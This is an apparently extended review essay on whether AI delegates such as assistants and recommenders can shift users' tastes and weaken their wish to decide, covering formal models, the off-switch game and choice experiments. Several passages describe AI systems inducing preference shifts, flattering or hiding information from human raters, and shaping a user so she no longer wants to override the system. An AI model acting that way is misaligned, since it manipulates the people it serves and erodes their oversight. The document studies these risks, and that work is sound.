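# Whether an AI delegate can change what people want until they no longer want to decide for themselves

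## When a person stops wanting to decide

Delegation means letting someone else make a decision on one's behalf. The person who hands over the decision is the principal, and whoever makes it is the delegate. A saver with a fund manager is a principal, and so is a patient who lets a doctor choose the treatment. The delegate can also be software, such as a recommender system that ranks films or articles, or an AI assistant that books, buys and replies for its user. In each case the principal can, at least in theory, take the decision back.

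The power to take decisions back protects people only if they still want to use it. When an AI assistant arranges someone's meals, reading and travel, that person may come to like what it picks, or may stop caring who chooses. Either change removes a reason to take decisions back, and the person may be content throughout.

Economists who study delegation have mostly worried about conflicting aims rather than changes in what the principal wants. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), an article on AI decision support, summarises their view that delegation saves the principal's attention but becomes risky when the delegate's aims differ from the principal's and its behaviour is hard to monitor. On this view, handing over a decision is efficient only if the two sides' preferences are close enough. The article also draws on a distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and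 real authority, which belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. A right to take decisions back is formal authority. If the delegate's choices pull the principal's preferences towards its own, the arrangement looks efficient by this standard even though the delegate has not improved.

Nadia, an invented example, has an AI assistant that picks her meals, news, holidays and investments. She probably did not hand over all four at once. Some AI systems give advice, some help with writing, and others carry out tasks with little human involvement. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that users keep different amounts of control across this range. Even final approval is not a complete safeguard, because AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express.

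*SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for designing AI agents, gives a hypothetical example of how delegation widens. A traveller tells an agent that New York's JFK airport is fine if it saves at least $100. The agent stores the remark, the traveller keeps accepting the bookings, and a one-off trade-off becomes a default, the option that takes effect if the traveller does nothing. That default may still apply after a shorter journey to the airport has become more important to the traveller. After several good bookings, the traveller tells the agent to book any flight under $400 without asking.

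Few people live like Nadia yet. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that outside AI agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026, out of 320 million rides and deliveries combined. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that half of 1,442 Australian adults would not let an agent do any of ten common activities without checking first. *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026) reports that, despite the willingness in its title, few would let AI move their savings or trade investments. News is an exception, because feeds already rank articles for readers who never chose to delegate. Direct evidence about people who have lived for years with an AI delegate is therefore scarce, so much of what follows comes from related cases.

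### Choice, belief, taste and the wish to decide

Suppose Nadia used to book beach holidays. For three years her assistant books her walking holidays in the mountains, and in the fourth year she books one herself. Her choice could have several explanations. She may have learned that mountain hotels are quieter than she had thought, which is a change of belief. She may like mountains more than she did, which is a change of taste, meaning a preference over the things chosen, such as meals, films, policies or holidays. Or her search may have shown her only mountain holidays, and neither her beliefs nor her tastes have changed.

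The wish to decide is a preference about who chooses, regardless of what is chosen. It can change independently of taste. Nadia might love beaches as much as ever but no longer care to plan her trips there, or she might be won over to mountains and still insist on planning every route.

People also have preferences about their own preferences, or meta-preferences. Nadia may enjoy the angry political stories in her feed and wish that she didn't, or object to anyone training her out of a taste without telling her. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layered in roughly this way, from momentary wants through goals and long-term commitments to abstract values. They also note, from a review of the psychological literature, that people often form a preference only when someone asks about it, and that the wording of the question affects the answer. This makes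 preferences hard to measure, because asking Nadia what she likes may change what she likes.

Tastes also change without any delegate, through age, company and experience. The relevant change here is an induced preference shift, meaning one caused by a system's choices, compared with how the person's preferences would have changed without it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) gives a reason for making this comparison: in large decisions, people don't only apply settled preferences to known options, but also try things, make mistakes and revise their idea of who they are, influenced by teachers, families and markets. Nadia's tastes would have changed between 35 and 45 anyway, so the fair comparison is with similar people who went on deciding for themselves, not with her earlier self.

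### When a principal takes a decision back

A simple rule puts these pieces together. The principal takes a decision back when

**v > g + c**

Here *v* is the value the principal places on deciding. The delegate's advantage, *g*, is how much better off the principal is with the delegate's choices than with their own, judged by the principal's present tastes and including time and money saved. The difficulty of resuming, *c*, is the time and effort the principal would need to start deciding again, such as relearning rusty skills, recovering lost passwords and undoing settings.

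There is good reason to think that *v* is real. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) devised an experiment to separate the value of a decision right from the benefits it brings, and found that the large majority of their subjects valued the right for its own sake. It is less clear what people value about it. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested three possible explanations in France and Japan: independence from others, power and self-reliance. In both countries, only self-reliance had a significant effect.

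Both *v* and *g* vary widely from task to task. Uber's chief executive says the median customer takes 50 seconds to order a ride, so an agent could save very little time and *g* is small. Airbnb's chief executive says 80% of travellers like researching their trips, which suggests that *v* is high. Osmonbekov reports both remarks. The two executives are not neutral, because their companies are building their own AI tools.

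A survey of 289 American adults with experience of AI gives firmer support. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a task people would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting to delegate 0.47 points more, and each extra point of expected savings with 0.07 points more. Trust and expected savings both belong to *g*. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with wanting to delegate 0.08 points less, and that worry is close to *v*. These associations are between answers people gave in one sitting and do not establish that trust causes delegation.

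The following figures illustrate the rule. They are made up, and the units are arbitrary.

| Nadia's situation | v | g | c | g + c | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Takes the decision back |
| The delegate is really better | 5 | 6 | 1 | 7 | Leaves it |
| Resuming is costly | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | Leaves it |
| Her tastes have moved towards its choices | 5 | 6 (3 by her old tastes) | 1 | 7 | Leaves it |
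| She cares less about deciding | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Leaves it |

All four ways of leaving the decision with the assistant look the same from outside. Nadia's preferences have changed only if her tastes have shifted or she cares less about deciding. If the assistant has become a better delegate, that is good news. If it is hard for her to take the decision back, that is an ordinary practical obstacle that a designer could reduce.

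Offering Nadia money to resume deciding would not show why she keeps delegating. She accepts once the payment exceeds *g* + *c* − *v*. That threshold is 2 whether the delegate is really better or her tastes have moved, and 0.5 whether resuming is costly or she cares less about deciding. The exact ties depend on the numbers chosen, but the problem is general because a payment reveals only the total. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher needs a record of Nadia's tastes and of her wish to decide from before the delegation, or a comparable group who never delegated.

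Real cases will be messier than the table. Small changes can add up. With *v* at 4.5, *g* at 3.4 and *c* at 1.2, Nadia leaves the decision with the assistant, although none of the three changes would have been enough on its own. She may also overrate the assistant because she is misinformed about it. This raises *g* in her eyes just as a change in her tastes would, but accurate information should bring it down again.

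Researchers have had the same difficulty explaining why shoppers tend to buy the brand they bought last time. In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) compared three reasons: loyalty, the trouble of searching, and learning about the product. These are roughly taste, cost and belief in the terms used here. Their data fitted loyalty but not the other two, so the explanations can sometimes be separated, though not easily. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues later described common ways of estimating the effect of past purchases as biased, and proposed using them to set bounds on its size.

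*Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on AI help in negotiations, shows how *v* and *g* can be confused. Participants who preferred an AI advisor to an AI delegate mostly said they wanted to keep control. That may reflect a high *v*, but the instructions deliberately left out how well the AI performed, and people who doubted its competence would also have chosen the advisor.

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) combines several of these explanations in a predicted end state called preference inversion, in which a person prefers to go on delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to the required standard, and discounts or denies the loss. Such a person has both a high *c* and a changed outlook. This combination may well occur, but the prediction is theoretical, and evidence of lost skill alone would not show that anyone's preferences had changed.

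The definition of *g* relies heavily on "present tastes", but Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to induce. Companies already tailor products to users as they are now. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT keeps a written profile of its user, sorted into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, and updates it in the background from their conversations. Most users would presumably want that. But neither an assistant's close fit with a person's current tastes nor the person's satisfaction can show how those tastes formed. Philosophers call a preference that has adjusted to what a person has or can get an adaptive preference, and they disagree about when the adjustment makes it suspect. Consent raises a similar difficulty, since a person may agree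 before the delegation (prior consent), during it (ongoing) or only after it has affected them (retrospective).

### What the evidence has to establish

The worry about AI delegates rests on three factual claims:

1. People's tastes move towards the delegate's choices.
2. People's wish to decide falls.
3. These changes last once the delegate has gone.

The claim about lasting change is easy to overlook, but it determines whether an occasional break from the assistant would help. A break would restore Nadia's old reasons for deciding only if her liking for mountains faded within a month of switching the assistant off.

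No single kind of study can test all of this. Researchers can use formal models to work out what a delegate would do to its user under stated assumptions. These models can show that a mechanism is possible and what would trigger it, but not that people respond as the equations assume.

Laboratory experiments are best at measuring changes in taste, because the experimenter can assign choices at random, measure liking before and after, and compare the results with those of an untreated group. But sessions are usually short and the stakes low, and experimenters can't tell whether an effect lasts unless they call the participants back. Trials with AI assistants are closer to Nadia's situation, but an assistant often gives reasons for its pick, so a participant who adopts the pick may have changed their beliefs without changing their tastes.

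Field experiments on recommender systems follow real users for longer. They mostly record clicks and viewing, which depend on what the feed offers as well as on what users like. To detect a change of taste, researchers have to see what users pick when the feed no longer selects for them. Researchers can learn little from these experiments about whether users want to decide, unless they also give users the option of selecting for themselves.

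The natural way to measure *v* is an experiment that tests how much people would pay to keep control. A single measurement gives only the level of *v*. To show that delegation lowers it, researchers would have to measure it again after some participants, picked at random, had spent time delegating.

Some populations have had governments, families or employers make choices for them for decades. Studying them lets researchers look at much longer periods than experiments cover, and sometimes there is a clear date when others stopped choosing for them. But these people weren't assigned at random, and incomes, information and much else usually changed on the same date, so it is hard to isolate the effect of delegation. An AI assistant may also affect people differently than these earlier delegates did.

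Usage records and surveys cover people who use AI assistants, and the records can show whether those people take decisions back less often over time. A decline would fit all four explanations in the table. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, by 0.16 on the 0-to-4 scale, after allowing for trust and expected savings. Using AI may have weakened their wish to do the task themselves, but it is just as possible that people who already cared little about the task were the first to try AI for it. A survey that questions people only once cannot show which came first.

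## Formal models of a delegate that changes its user's tastes

An AI assistant that books Nadia's holidays could shift her preference from beaches to mountains without anyone intending it. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, her liking for beach holidays is 0.6 and her liking for mountain holidays is 0.5. Each mountain holiday raises her liking for mountains by 0.15, up to 0.95, while her liking for beaches stays the same. The assistant's developers have trained it to maximise her total satisfaction over all the holidays it books.

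| Holidays booked | All beaches | All mountains, by her tastes at the time | All mountains, by her original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.15 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.95 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.6 | 5.0 |

An assistant that plans one or two holidays ahead books beaches for Nadia. One that plans three or more ahead books mountains, because her enjoyment once she has come to like them outweighs the early loss. Over ten holidays, mountains score 8.6 by her changed tastes but only 5.0 by her original tastes, compared with 6.0 for beaches.

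The assistant's goal doesn't mention changing Nadia, but her tastes affect its score, and her liking for mountains has more room to grow. It isn't obvious that the assistant has wronged her, since a friend who dragged her up hills until she loved them would have done much the same. We can calculate one total using her old tastes and another using her new ones, but the calculation doesn't determine which total matters.

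The incentive also depends on how easily tastes change. If each trip raised her liking for mountains by only 0.02, ten mountain holidays would give 5.9 and the assistant would stay with beaches. The example shows that a delegate can gain by changing tastes, but how often real delegates do depends on facts about people.

### Penalising a system for moving tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied the same incentive in recommender systems, which choose what to show their users. They suggest that some tastes may be easier to satisfy because there is more content for them, or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with lukewarm ones. Standard measures of engagement don't account for the change in tastes itself, so a recommender that completely overwrote someone's tastes would still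 score well as long as that person stayed engaged.

One proposal is for designers to forecast how a new recommender will change users' tastes before they release it. This is difficult because nobody can observe tastes directly. A company knows only which items it showed and which ones the user picked.

The researchers therefore trained a neural network on records of this kind. The network uses a user's history to estimate the user's tastes at the next step. The researchers must supply a separate formula that turns those tastes into the odds of picking each item on the next list. Training adjusts the network until the odds fit the choices users made. The researchers can then forecast how tastes would change under a recommender that no one has used, by drawing a list from it, sampling a choice, adding that choice to the history and repeating the process.

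A forecast doesn't show whether a change is unwanted. Carroll and colleagues name some changes they are willing to trust, which they call "safe shifts", rather than defining which changes are good. The crudest safe shift is no change. Their preferred one is the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random, which is a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They then compare the value of the items a user chose under the user's actual tastes with their value under the tastes a safe shift would have produced. For Nadia's ten mountain holidays, with her original tastes as the baseline, the gap is 8.6 − 5.0 = 3.6.

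The penalty adds two terms to the recommender's objective, which otherwise measures value only by the user's current tastes. One term measures value by the user's initial tastes, and the other by the tastes the user would have had under random recommendations. The researchers gave all three terms equal weight.

In their simulation, the researchers represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle, with all users starting close together. They made users more predictable in two regions of the circle, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. They then compared recommenders that looked only one step ahead with recommenders that planned for the long term.

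| Recommender | Value by tastes at the time | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement and drove users into one narrow region of taste. What they consumed there was worth almost nothing when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might not accept it.

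These figures come from runs in which the researchers had full access to the simulated users. A real company would have to rely on the learned model, so the researchers also trained and scored recommenders with it. The penalised recommender still scored higher, but the learned model overestimated the unpenalised one's combined score, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A designer could use such a model to rank two recommenders, but would be unwise to trust its estimate of how much harm the worse one does.

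The penalty also needs careful tuning. With equal weights and a baseline in which Nadia's tastes never change, ten mountain holidays score 8.6 + 5.0 + 5.0 = 18.6 and ten beach holidays score 18.0, so the assistant still books mountains. The random baseline penalizes the shift in her tastes even less, because an assistant that booked at random would send her to the mountains about half the time and shift her tastes too. People who keep booking for themselves remain the fairer comparison.

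These results show that a recommender can have an incentive to change its users' tastes, but they don't show that it would change the tastes of real people. The researchers programmed the simulated users to change and deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender could benefit from that change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and say they cannot guarantee the same results with real users.

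### Whose tastes should count

Penalizing a delegate for changing tastes assumes that some earlier or untouched set of tastes deserves protection. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system observes a state, takes an action, moves to a new state and collects a reward. The rule that assigns rewards is normally fixed, but in their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, it can change.

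R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s′*. Here θ is the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they would rate that step. The system's action can change both the state of the world and θ, so Nadia may now give a high rating to a holiday she would once have rated low. If one plan is best under every θ the person could reach, there is no conflict. Otherwise, the model has no single best answer until someone decides which ratings count.

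The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob rates being shown one at −100. The first exposure makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them, the total is positive from the third exposure onwards, so the system always converts him if it plans that far ahead.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose ratings count. The table applies them to Nadia's ten holidays, on the assumption that without the assistant she would have booked a beach holiday every time and her tastes would have stayed the same.

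| What the system maximises | Result for Nadia | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward: satisfaction by her tastes at each moment | Mountains, 8.6 to 6.0 | Favours moving tastes whenever that pays in the long run |
| Final reward: all ten holidays by her tastes at the end | Mountains, 9.5 to 6.0 | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward: all ten by her tastes at the start | Beaches, 6.0 to 5.0 | Locks in her starting tastes, and can still cause lasting unhappiness |
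| Natural shifts reward: by the tastes she would have had without the system | Beaches, 6.0 to 5.0 | Gives up on helping her improve on those tastes, and still permits some unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward: by her tastes at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the system | Beaches | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward: the next holiday only | Beaches, 0.6 to 0.5 | Makes the system less capable, and permits clickbait |
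| Privileged reward: by whichever tastes someone has declared correct | Depends on the tastes declared | Somebody has to choose them |
| ParetoUD: the best plan that is no worse than inaction by any tastes she could reach | Beaches | Often permits only inaction |

Recommender systems trained for long-run engagement optimize something close to real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues studied a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of tastes and cannot reverse a change from one to the other. They proved that if average satisfaction after the change would be higher than the best average available without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will cause the change, even if the difference is small.

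Final reward is worse in one respect, since it can favour influence even when the system plans for a single step. One mountain holiday raises Nadia's liking for mountains to 0.65, so if she rates the trip after coming home, mountains already score higher than beaches. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training chatbots on human feedback, where people judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then score well by flattering its judges or hiding information from them.

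Initial reward, which rates everything by a person's initial tastes, gives Nadia her beaches, but it can also entrench tastes that a person would later have questioned. Charlie, another of the paper's examples, starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot built to satisfy those first preferences would keep encouraging the patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Initial reward also doesn't rule out moving people away from their initial tastes. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one he hates it. An assistant that rated outcomes by his first ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

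Another possible remedy is to have the assistant plan less far ahead. This removes influence that takes many steps or brings rewards slowly, so an assistant that plans only two holidays ahead leaves Nadia's tastes alone. But it also keeps the system from accounting for long-term harms. Clickbait gets more clicks today but loses the reader's trust later, and a system that optimizes only for today's clicks will keep serving it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning.

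ParetoUD, their own proposal, errs in the other direction. It permits influence only if every version of the person would rate the outcome at least as highly as having no system. By Nadia's original tastes, nine beach holidays and one in the mountains are worth 5.9, compared with 6.0 for ten beach holidays. The rule would therefore forbid the assistant from booking even one trip to the mountains for her to try, which most people would think far too strict.

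No adjustment to the formula is likely to settle the matter, because the same numbers can fit both good and bad influence. If the example used physiotherapy exercises that Bob hates until he has done a few, instead of conspiracy theories, most people would reverse their verdict. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, and they think AI assistants might too. They acknowledge an important gap in their model, which cannot directly express meta-preferences (preferences about which preferences to have).

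### Influence without an incentive

In the 2022 simulation, the recommenders that looked only one step ahead had no incentive to change users' tastes over the long term. They still pulled users towards the same region of taste as the long-term recommender, though less strongly, so removing that incentive doesn't stop a recommender from changing what users want.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang et al., 2019) distinguishes two effects that people often confuse. Repeated exposure to a kind of item strengthens or weakens the user's interest in it, while the system also limits the selection the user sees. The paper models the user's interest as a quantity that changes over time, derives conditions under which it becomes extreme, and simulates the process with several standard learning algorithms.

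A variant of Nadia's case shows how this can happen. Suppose she starts out liking beaches and mountains equally, at 0.5, and each holiday raises her liking for that kind of holiday by 0.15. Her assistant plans only one trip ahead and always books what she currently likes best. Since she has no favorite at first, it picks the first trip at random. If it picks mountains, her liking for them rises to 0.65, so the assistant keeps booking them, and she ends at 0.95 for mountains and 0.5 for beaches. If it had picked beaches first, she would have ended up just as attached to beaches.

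A penalty on long-term planning would do nothing here because no such planning occurs, but variety does help. *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020) describes a remedy from Jiang and colleagues, who found that random exploration across a large pool of items could slow the loop. For Nadia, that would mean an occasional holiday that her assistant did not expect her to like best, and she might well regard it as a mistake.

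Limited selection can matter even if tastes never change. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. Its model tracks "decisive coalitions", groups whose agreement is enough to settle a question. In a council of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote, so there are ten three-member decisive coalitions. If AI systems replaced two of the council's members, only one of those ten would be entirely human.

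In that example, fewer people take part in the decision and AI systems gain a say in it. These are two of the three routes by which Moon and Boudreaux think AI could reduce human control. The third is agenda control, where an AI system decides which options people see. Suppose the council keeps its five human members but an AI system cuts twenty possible sites for a school down to two. A count of who votes would show no change, although the system has ruled out eighteen sites. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about this work, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three because people wouldn't know about the options they had lost. He adds that the loss might even feel like a relief.

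The model concerns groups rather than one person's tastes, but agenda control also applies to Nadia, because her assistant may show her only mountain holidays. If those holidays also change her tastes, a shortlist that at first restricted her choices may come to match what she wants.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the system handles. These measures are sensible, but a fall in overrides would be as ambiguous as a fall in how often people take decisions back from the system.

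### When people adapt to what they have

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker starts from the person, whereas the models so far have treated the person as passive, with tastes that respond to exposure. Economists usually judge an outcome by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which is difficult if the outcome also shapes those preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he compares this to measuring a table with a ruler whose length depends on the table. He thinks preferences can still be a useful measure if they change in a known pattern.

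He calls that pattern adaptive preferences and defines it for any two situations, *x* and *y*:

**If someone used to *x* prefers *y* to *x*, then someone used to *y* also prefers *y* to *x*.**

His example is a person who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris. After moving and getting used to Paris, that person still prefers it. Under this definition, moving to something you prefer never makes you wish you had stayed. Fixed preferences also meet the definition, as a special case.

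Under this definition, someone used to *x* may prefer *x*, while someone used to *y* prefers *y*. Suppose Nadia has a twin who starts with the same tastes but whose assistant books beaches. After ten holidays, Nadia likes mountains at 0.95 and beaches at 0.6, while her twin likes beaches at 0.6 and mountains at 0.5. Each prefers the kind of holiday her assistant booked, so asking them whether they are content would not reveal which assistant had served its user better.

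Von Weizsäcker asks whether a person could get from one situation to another by a series of steps, each of which they would prefer at the time, as their tastes change. If such a path leads from *x* to *y* but none leads back, *y* is in a sense better. This works only if the steps never form a circle, and his first theorem gives conditions under which they can't.

The proof is short if satisfaction can be expressed as a number and people enjoy any situation most once they are used to it. Write U(*x*; *y*) for the satisfaction that someone used to *y* gets from *x*. Along a path of improvements from *x*₀ to *x*₁ to *x*₂,

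U(*x*₀; *x*₀) < U(*x*₁; *x*₀) ≤ U(*x*₁; *x*₁) < U(*x*₂; *x*₁) ≤ U(*x*₂; *x*₂).

Each "<" holds because the person prefers the next step, and each "≤" holds because they then get used to it. The number keeps rising, so the path can never return to its starting point.

Without that assumption the theorem needs others, among them that preferences vary smoothly and that more of everything is always better. Von Weizsäcker gives a counterexample with three separate options, which could be three kinds of holiday. Suppose that after a beach holiday Nadia would prefer mountains, after mountains she would prefer cities, and after cities she would prefer beaches. Her preferences can still meet his definition of adaptive preferences. An assistant could propose each change in turn, win her sincere approval every time and bring her back to where she began. The summary of *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional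 Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014) states the result as "if and only if preferences are adaptive", without the extra conditions, but they matter when a delegate chooses among a few distinct options.

The theorem also supports Nadia's original assistant less than it might seem to. Her first mountain holiday was worth 0.5 to her when a beach holiday was worth 0.6, so it was not an improvement by her tastes at the time, and she would have turned it down. She went only because she had delegated the decision and the assistant didn't have to ask.

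Von Weizsäcker would not necessarily object to that. He admires entrepreneurs, with Steve Jobs as his main example, who launch products that most people would have rejected in advance and then buy eagerly. But he also sees room for abuse. A person with a fixed budget may have two stable resting points, one better than the other, and may stay at the worse one because every small move away from it looks like a loss. A seller can profit by steering customers to the worse one. He suggests that advertising might be illegitimate if it keeps people at a worse resting point where they would not otherwise have stayed, and he gives cigarettes as a likely case. The same test could be applied to an assistant that earned commission from mountain hotels, but this would require knowing where its users would otherwise have settled.

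In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, a comment on this theory, the economist Christoph Vanberg raises two objections. The first concerns the theory's assumption that people prefer a path of improvements to standing still, even though they know their tastes will change along the way. Vanberg finds this plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano but much less so for someone acquiring a taste for alcohol or tobacco. He also worries that a ranking of end points could justify coercion. If *z* is "truly" better than *x*, an official might force people to take *z* at once, although they would have agreed to reach it only gradually. An assistant that skipped the steps for its user's own good would be open to the same criticism. Vanberg adds that anyone who thinks people should be free to choose does not need a single correct ranking.

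People may also partly choose their own tastes. Carroll and colleagues based their simulated users on *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021) by Bernheim and colleagues. In their adaptation, a user forms expectations about what the recommender will offer, then shifts towards tastes that those offers would satisfy, while still giving some weight to present tastes. Suppose Nadia expects eight of her next ten holidays to be in the mountains. With her original tastes, her expected enjoyment averages 0.52 per holiday. If she chose to raise her liking for mountains to 0.95, the average would be 0.88, a gain of 0.36. If she expected only two mountain holidays, the same change would gain her only 0.09.

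On this account, Nadia takes part in the change and may have good reason to. But the assistant controls what she expects, and therefore which outlook is convenient for her. Even if she is making the best of what is on offer, she is responding to someone else's selection. The users in the 2022 simulation were built to find such changes convenient. If real people keep their tastes more stubbornly, a recommender will gain less from trying to change them than the simulation suggests.

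### Why asking permission may not be enough

A natural safeguard is to have the assistant ask before it acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives the best-known formal argument for this. It models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. When the robot is uncertain how good its action would be for the human, and the human is at least somewhat rational, the robot does better by leaving the decision to the human, so it has a reason to let the human switch it off.

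Suppose Nadia's assistant has found a holiday that is equally likely to be worth +6 or −4 to her. Booking it without asking gives an average of +1, and doing nothing gives 0. If the assistant asks, she accepts the good trip and refuses the bad one, for an average of +3. Asking raises the average by 2 because her answer contains information the assistant lacks. In general, if the action is worth *U*, asking a rational person yields the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the average from acting without asking or from doing nothing.

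The argument holds even if Nadia sometimes gives the wrong answer. If she does so with probability *p*, asking yields 3 − 5*p*, which beats booking without asking as long as *p* is below 0.4. The argument fails if the assistant is sure that it knows what she wants and also thinks she makes mistakes. As *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains, a robot that is certain has a reason to defer only if the human is rational. A robot that is too uncertain is also of little use, because it constantly asks.

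These versions of the argument all assume that the assistant may not know what Nadia wants but doesn't shape it, which is why her answer is informative. Suppose instead that before asking, the assistant fills her news feed with mountain scenery for a month, after which she would say yes to either trip. By her original tastes, asking now gives an average of +1, the same as booking without asking, because her answer no longer gives any information about what she wanted before. The off-switch still works, but Nadia doesn't want to use it.

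Nadia sincerely agrees to the holiday and enjoys it. This differs from human error, where a person who agrees by mistake may regret the trip and correct the assistant next time.

Whether the assistant has a reason to do this depends on its goal. If it aims to satisfy the tastes she had before it influenced her, changing them is self-defeating, because it destroys information the assistant needs and cuts the average from 3 to 1. If it aims for her approval, or for her satisfaction afterwards, changing her tastes may help it succeed. So the case for deference is strongest for an assistant that aims to satisfy tastes it has not influenced. But that goal has the same problems as initial reward, including a therapy chatbot that never lets Charlie change his mind.

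Repeated exchanges make the problem harder because the assistant's earlier choices can shape what the person wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the argument for people who communicate their preferences imperfectly, but it covers only a single exchange, where there are no earlier choices to have this effect, and leaves repeated exchanges to later research. After three years of bookings, Nadia answers with tastes that her assistant's choices helped to form.

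## Laboratory experiments on choices and defaults that create preferences

In the formal models, Nadia comes to like mountains because the equations are written to produce that change. Experiments can test whether real people's tastes respond to what they choose, or to what someone else chooses for them. The oldest line of work began in 1956, when the psychologist Jack Brehm published the free-choice experiment, which tests whether people like an option more after choosing it.

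In the experiment, participants first rate or rank a set of items, such as art prints. They then choose between two items with similar ratings or ranks, and finally rate or rank the whole set again. Researchers add the distance the chosen item has risen to the distance the rejected item has fallen, and call the total the "spread". For fifty years they repeatedly found a positive spread, and most took it as proof that choosing changes preferences.

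Psychologists have two main explanations for why choosing might change preferences. In cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable after a hard choice because they have given up something attractive and accepted something with flaws, so they revise their opinions of both. In self-perception theory, people work out what they like partly by looking at what they have done. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, give the example of a shopper who remembers buying a brand of shampoo but forgets that it was on promotion, so she assumes she had a good reason and buys it again.

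Either process could affect someone who approves an assistant's suggestions. When Nadia accepts a mountain hotel that her assistant proposed, she has made a kind of choice, and making it may lead her to like mountains a little more.

### A flaw in the free-choice experiment

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the experiment would produce a positive spread even if nobody's tastes changed. They assumed only that people's rankings and choices both reflect their preferences, and that the rankings are imprecise. Someone who ranks one print seventh and another ninth may actually prefer the ninth, or may prefer the seventh by far more than two places. The person's choice between the prints is some evidence of which is true, and researchers then use that same choice to decide which movements in the rankings count as spread.

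Suppose 100 people with perfectly stable tastes rank one print seventh and another ninth. When they choose between the two, 75 take the seventh and 25 take the ninth. The figures below are invented. The "lead" is how many places the seventh print is ahead of the ninth.

| Group | Lead in first ranking | Average lead in second ranking | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 who choose the seventh print | 2 | 3 | 1 |
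| 25 who choose the ninth print | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| All 100 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

On average, the two prints are exactly as far apart as before. The researcher still records a spread of 1.5, because each person's movement counts as positive when it favors the print that person chose.

A control group like Brehm's, which ranked the items twice without choosing between them, doesn't solve the problem, because researchers usually dropped the participants who chose the lower-ranked item, about a quarter of them, and compared the rest with the whole control group. In the example, the 75 people left would have a spread of 1, compared with 0 for a control group with the same stable tastes.

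The same mistake is easier to see with fruit. A child rates an apple, a banana and a cherry equally, then picks the apple over the banana. Three orders of preference fit that choice, and in two of them the cherry also beats the banana. So if the child next chooses between the banana and the cherry, they should pick the banana only about a third of the time, even if their tastes haven't changed. In an earlier study, four-year-olds choosing between stickers picked the previously rejected option 37% of the time, compared with 53% among children who hadn't made a first choice. The researchers had expected 50% if tastes were stable, so they interpreted the 37% as a change of taste.

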